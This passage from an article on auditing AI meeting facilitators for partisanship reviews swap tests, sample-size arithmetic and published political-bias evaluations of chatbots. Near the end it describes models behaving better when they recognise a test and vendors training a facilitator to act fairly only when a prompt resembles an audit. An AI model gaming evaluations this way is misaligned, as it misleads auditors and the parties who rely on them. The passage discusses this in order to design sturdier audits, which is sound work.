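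In the city's real logs, the tenants are always both the weaker party and the party that wants repairs, so b can't be separated from c using these logs alone. The tester has to create cases in which the people who want repairs are the stronger side.

### A swap test with countries

The closest worked example comes from international law. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios about acts such as war crimes and gave them to seven models with publicly downloadable weights. The models had to classify the act, rate its severity or defend one of the countries. Each prompt came in two versions, identical except that the aggressor and target were swapped. A judge model scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for differences in wording, severity, argument, legal standards and blame.

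All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than they treated the controls, which were invented countries and real countries without a recent conflict. The gap ranged from 0.50 to 2.11 points.

The controls are the best part of the design, because two long answers will always differ somewhat. The researchers also reworded the opening sentence of some prompts without swapping the countries, and this alone produced substantial differences. Swapping countries in conflict or tension added another 1.24 points. Anyone testing a facilitator needs a similar baseline to distinguish bias from ordinary inconsistency.

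The judge scored every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and rescored some pairs with the countries' names hidden, which hardly changed the results. On a random sample of pairs, its scores were fairly close to those of two human annotators.

Refusals complicated the results. In 22.3% of the pairs of countries in conflict or tension, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario as false for one country but not the other. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest bias score partly because it often refused both versions. A facilitator that rarely intervened would look even-handed for the same reason, so testers should report how much a facilitator helps the parties as well as how equally it helps them.

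### Comparing decisions with and without a facilitator

A facilitator can treat both sides alike in every message and still shift what they decide, like the facilitators in the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues. To detect this, a tester compares facilitated groups with groups that have no facilitator. It is most efficient to have each group make two similar decisions, one with the facilitator and one without, in random order. The number of groups needed is

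G = (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where d is the smallest effect worth detecting, measured in standard deviations of the difference between a group's two results. The two z values set the error rates. For a test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no effect, z₁ is 1.960. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, z₂ is 0.842. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the tester therefore needs 7.85 / 0.04, or about 197 groups. Detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many.

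If each group can decide only once, the test needs about 393 groups with a facilitator and 393 without, and d is now measured in standard deviations of the result itself. A real dispute over roofs happens only once, so most tests will have to use invented disputes.

Even large experiments can have too little statistical power. In their second study, Parisi and colleagues wanted to detect an effect of 0.19 standard deviations, with a stricter significance level because they were making two comparisons. By their formula, they needed 264 groups, but only 225 finished. They had also chosen the sample size to detect changes in agreement, not in the charities' shares.

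The same arithmetic explains why people don't notice small steering in a single meeting. Suppose the difference between a group's two results has a standard deviation of 15 units, and the facilitator lowers the tenants' result by three units on average. If the differences follow a normal curve, the tenants would do worse with the facilitator in about 58% of groups, compared with 50% by chance alone. No tenant could infer anything from one result, and in real talks they would have no second result to compare it with. But across a thousand such disputes, tenants would lose about 3,000 units.

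Even a ban on interruptions can change who gets what, so a shift in decisions isn't necessarily partisan. Testers can combine the two methods by running the outcome test in both swapped versions. If the shift favors the weaker side in both, the facilitator is correcting an imbalance, which it should have declared. If it favors the people who want repairs in both, the facilitator is partisan.

### How even-handed leading models are

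Developers have mostly published tests of chatbots that answer one person at a time. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grader model scored each answer from 0 to 1 (lower is better) for faults such as stating political opinions as the chatbot's own or covering one side more fully. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones, the worst of which averaged 0.138.

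Bias appeared mainly when prompts were emotionally charged, and charged liberal prompts had the strongest effect. That is a concern for the redevelopment talks, where the tenants will probably be angrier than the planner. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show signs of political bias. This figure is less relevant to a facilitator because few people ask ChatGPT politically slanted questions, while every session of the talks is about a dispute.

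Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is closer to a swap test. It used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy. A grader checked whether each model helped equally with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

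Sonnet 4.5 was also the grader, which is a conflict of interest. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. A grader with that weakness would also pass a facilitator that thanked a tenant for her question without answering it.

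A later test suggests that a model can help both sides equally and still treat them differently in its rhetoric. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) paired 50 counterpart topics from American politics, such as socialism and capitalism, and asked models to argue for and against each. One judge looked for differences in rhetoric, such as caveats or moralising on only one side, and another scored how helpful each answer was. The researchers also ran Anthropic's paired requests.

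| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness test | Consistency of rhetoric | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The low scores for rhetoric call for some caution, because socialism and capitalism have different histories and a fair critic wouldn't criticize them identically. Still, a facilitator that added "however" to every summary of the tenants' case and never to the city's would score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

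Better instructions may not fix this. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, rhetoric became more consistent but helpfulness fell at about the same rate. Reinforcement learning worked better, raising a small model, Qwen3-14B, from 20.9% to 61.5% on rhetoric and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness. But the training treated the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer as balanced. A facilitator that learned to look for midpoints might favor whichever side opened with the more extreme demand.

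*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, November 2026), the newest independent study, had 11 models write for and against 14 topics in 16 languages. A judge model found 14.5% of the pairs uneven, with the worst results on gender, immigration and climate change. Other judges were more lenient but agreed on which topics were worst. The uneven pairs favoured the side arguing for the topic 11.5 times as often as the side arguing against it, and the same tendency appeared in all 11 models.

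The "for" side had no fixed political direction in this study, since the topics included both environmental policies and defence operations. If facilitators have the same habit, they would favour whoever proposes a change, which on the panel of five means the four members who want to close the street. A tester could check by asking instead whether the street should stay open to cars, which would put the lone member on the "for" side.

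Amayuelas and colleagues also asked each model for neutral passages and measured where these fell between the model's own arguments for and against. The language of the prompt accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. Tenants who read a summary in their own language might therefore get a different slant than the city's officials do, though the particular translations may explain part of this effect. Differences between answers to the ten differently worded prompts in each set accounted for 88% of the total variation. A single answer is a poor guide to a model's leanings, so a swap test should repeat every case in many wordings.

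Political questionnaires are an even poorer guide, so a city can't use one to rule out a partisan facilitator. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models in 300 configurations. Most leaned libertarian-left on average, but their scores shifted considerably with the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format. When a model played a political role, its quadrant on the compass had no simple relationship to its biases in other tasks.

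### What these tests miss about group conversation

In nearly all of these tests, a model gives one answer to one person. It never has to choose between two people who both want to speak, summarise one side's words for the other, or decide whether to stay silent. Small differences in treatment also can't build up, as they could in a deliberation. If a facilitator replied slightly more warmly to the city's planner, the planner could write more, which would give the facilitator more of the city's material to summarise.

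Some tests now cover longer exchanges. In July 2026 Anthropic introduced a multi-turn evaluation for Opus 5, but it covered election integrity. *ProMediConv* (2026) provides 972 text-only cases of legal mediation with several parties, all from China. It measures a mediator's effectiveness by how the parties' states shift, so a mediator could score well by moving one side much more than the other. The cases could still be a good basis for a swap test if a researcher exchanged the parties and measured how the mediator treated each one.

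### What testing cannot settle

A tester can estimate b only after someone has decided who counts as weaker. If the rule is "has no lawyer", helping the tenants is a correction. A critic who sees them as an organised minority facing silent taxpayers would label the same sessions the other way round and conclude that the facilitator had helped the stronger side. Testers can measure how often a definition favours each side. If "has no lawyer" identifies the tenants as weaker in 95 of 100 housing disputes, a facilitator following that rule will predictably help tenants even when c is zero. Whether that is fair or partisan is a political question that the parties have to answer before anyone runs the regression.

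Developers face similar disputes about neutrality. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition. Fortune reports that the company publicised its test while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". A developer under such pressure has a reason to choose a definition the government will accept.

A model might also behave better when it recognises a test. It can recognise a swapped transcript that is too tidy or describes an unlikely situation, such as a city that can't afford a lawyer facing tenants who can. When Abboud and colleagues told models in the *Poli-Bias* experiments to accept the scenario as given, the measured bias of three of them fell, so part of that bias had come from the models treating the events as implausible.

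Developers can deliberately train a model to be fairer when it sees a particular cue. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes labelling training examples by editorial perspective, in the hope that the label "UNBIASED" will later make a model more even-handed. The purpose is benign, but a vendor could use the same method to make a facilitator act fairly whenever a prompt resembles an audit. The proposal also takes the categories and task types for its 3,240 new training pairs from Anthropic's public test. A model trained on such pairs may do well on that test without being fairer in a meeting.

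Testers can make tests harder for the facilitator to recognise by replaying real discussions, with the participants' consent, and changing only what the swap requires. They can also compare test results with live logs. If a facilitator invites quiet conservatives and progressives to speak equally often in tests but not in similar live sessions, it may be recognising the tests. Even a perfect match wouldn't rule this out, because the live sessions may not include a situation in which it would behave differently.

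Testers can cheaply run thousands of complete sessions with simulated participants, with either side in the weaker position. But groups of language models agree more readily than people do, so a simulated tenant might accept a nudge that a real one would resist. A simulated tenant may also never get tired, lose her temper or fear for her lease. Simulations are useful for finding faults quickly, but testers need real groups to learn how much a fault changes decisions or to conclude that a facilitator is not partisan.

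### Logs, auditors and access for both sides

The reliability of a test depends on the facilitator's log, which should include the exact prompt, the model version, every public and private message, each moment when the facilitator considered speaking and didn't, and all drafts of the summary. The log should also record which party the facilitator treated as weaker and why, because an auditor needs this to check b against the stated range.

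*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* suggests a way to trace a summary's wording to its source. The software removes one person's contribution, writes the passage again and compares the two versions. If a sentence about failed repairs stays the same without the tenant's message, that message probably wasn't its source. The proposal also lets participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them. Everyone gets three challenges per round, and people with less common views get up to two more, under the formula 3 + 2(1 − p), where p is the share of the group that holds their view. On the panel of five, the lone member would get 4.6 challenges and each of the others 3.4, before rounding. Giving extra challenges to people with less common views is itself an equalising rule, so a facilitator that used it would have to declare it.

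An outside auditor could read the full log while the parties see only the public messages and the number of private ones. As with the facilitator, both sides should choose the auditor together, and neither should control the auditor's fee.

The auditor also needs to run the facilitator, because a log doesn't show what would have happened after a swap. The auditor needs access to the same model, prompt and settings that the parties use, since a vendor's demonstration copy may behave differently. The method can be public, but the test transcripts should stay secret so that nobody can train on them. The auditor should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or the prompt.

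Equal access to the results won't help the two sides equally, so the audit budget should also pay for someone to explain the results to the tenants and run the comparisons they ask for. Each side should have a limit on its requests.

Both sides should get the facilitator's test results before they sign an agreement, because results published months later won't restore what a side has lost. If a fault is discovered only after signing, the agreement should let either side reopen the affected terms under a different facilitator.
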